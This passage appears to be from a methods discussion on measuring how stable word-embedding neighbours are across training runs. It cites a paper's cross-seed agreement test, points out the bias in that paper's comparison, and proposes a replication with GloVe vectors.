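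*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) applies a stricter version of this check to groups of related tokens in the output layer of a language model. The groups come from auxiliary networks trained with different seeds. The paper keeps only the tokens on which two runs agree, then measures how many of them a third run recovers. The third run recovered 72% to 75%, compared with 43% to 49% for a method based on nearest neighbours. The comparison favours the auxiliary networks, since two of them defined the correct answers, but the design is worth copying. If recurrent neighbours are chosen from some of the runs, counting how many reappear in the other runs gives a fairer estimate of their stability than counting in the runs used to choose them.

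All these runs start from the same word2vec file, so they can't show which neighbours are artefacts of that file. Repeating a few runs with another set of pre-trained vectors, such as GloVe, would test this. If a neighbour disappears with the new vectors, it probably came from pre-training and not from the labels.
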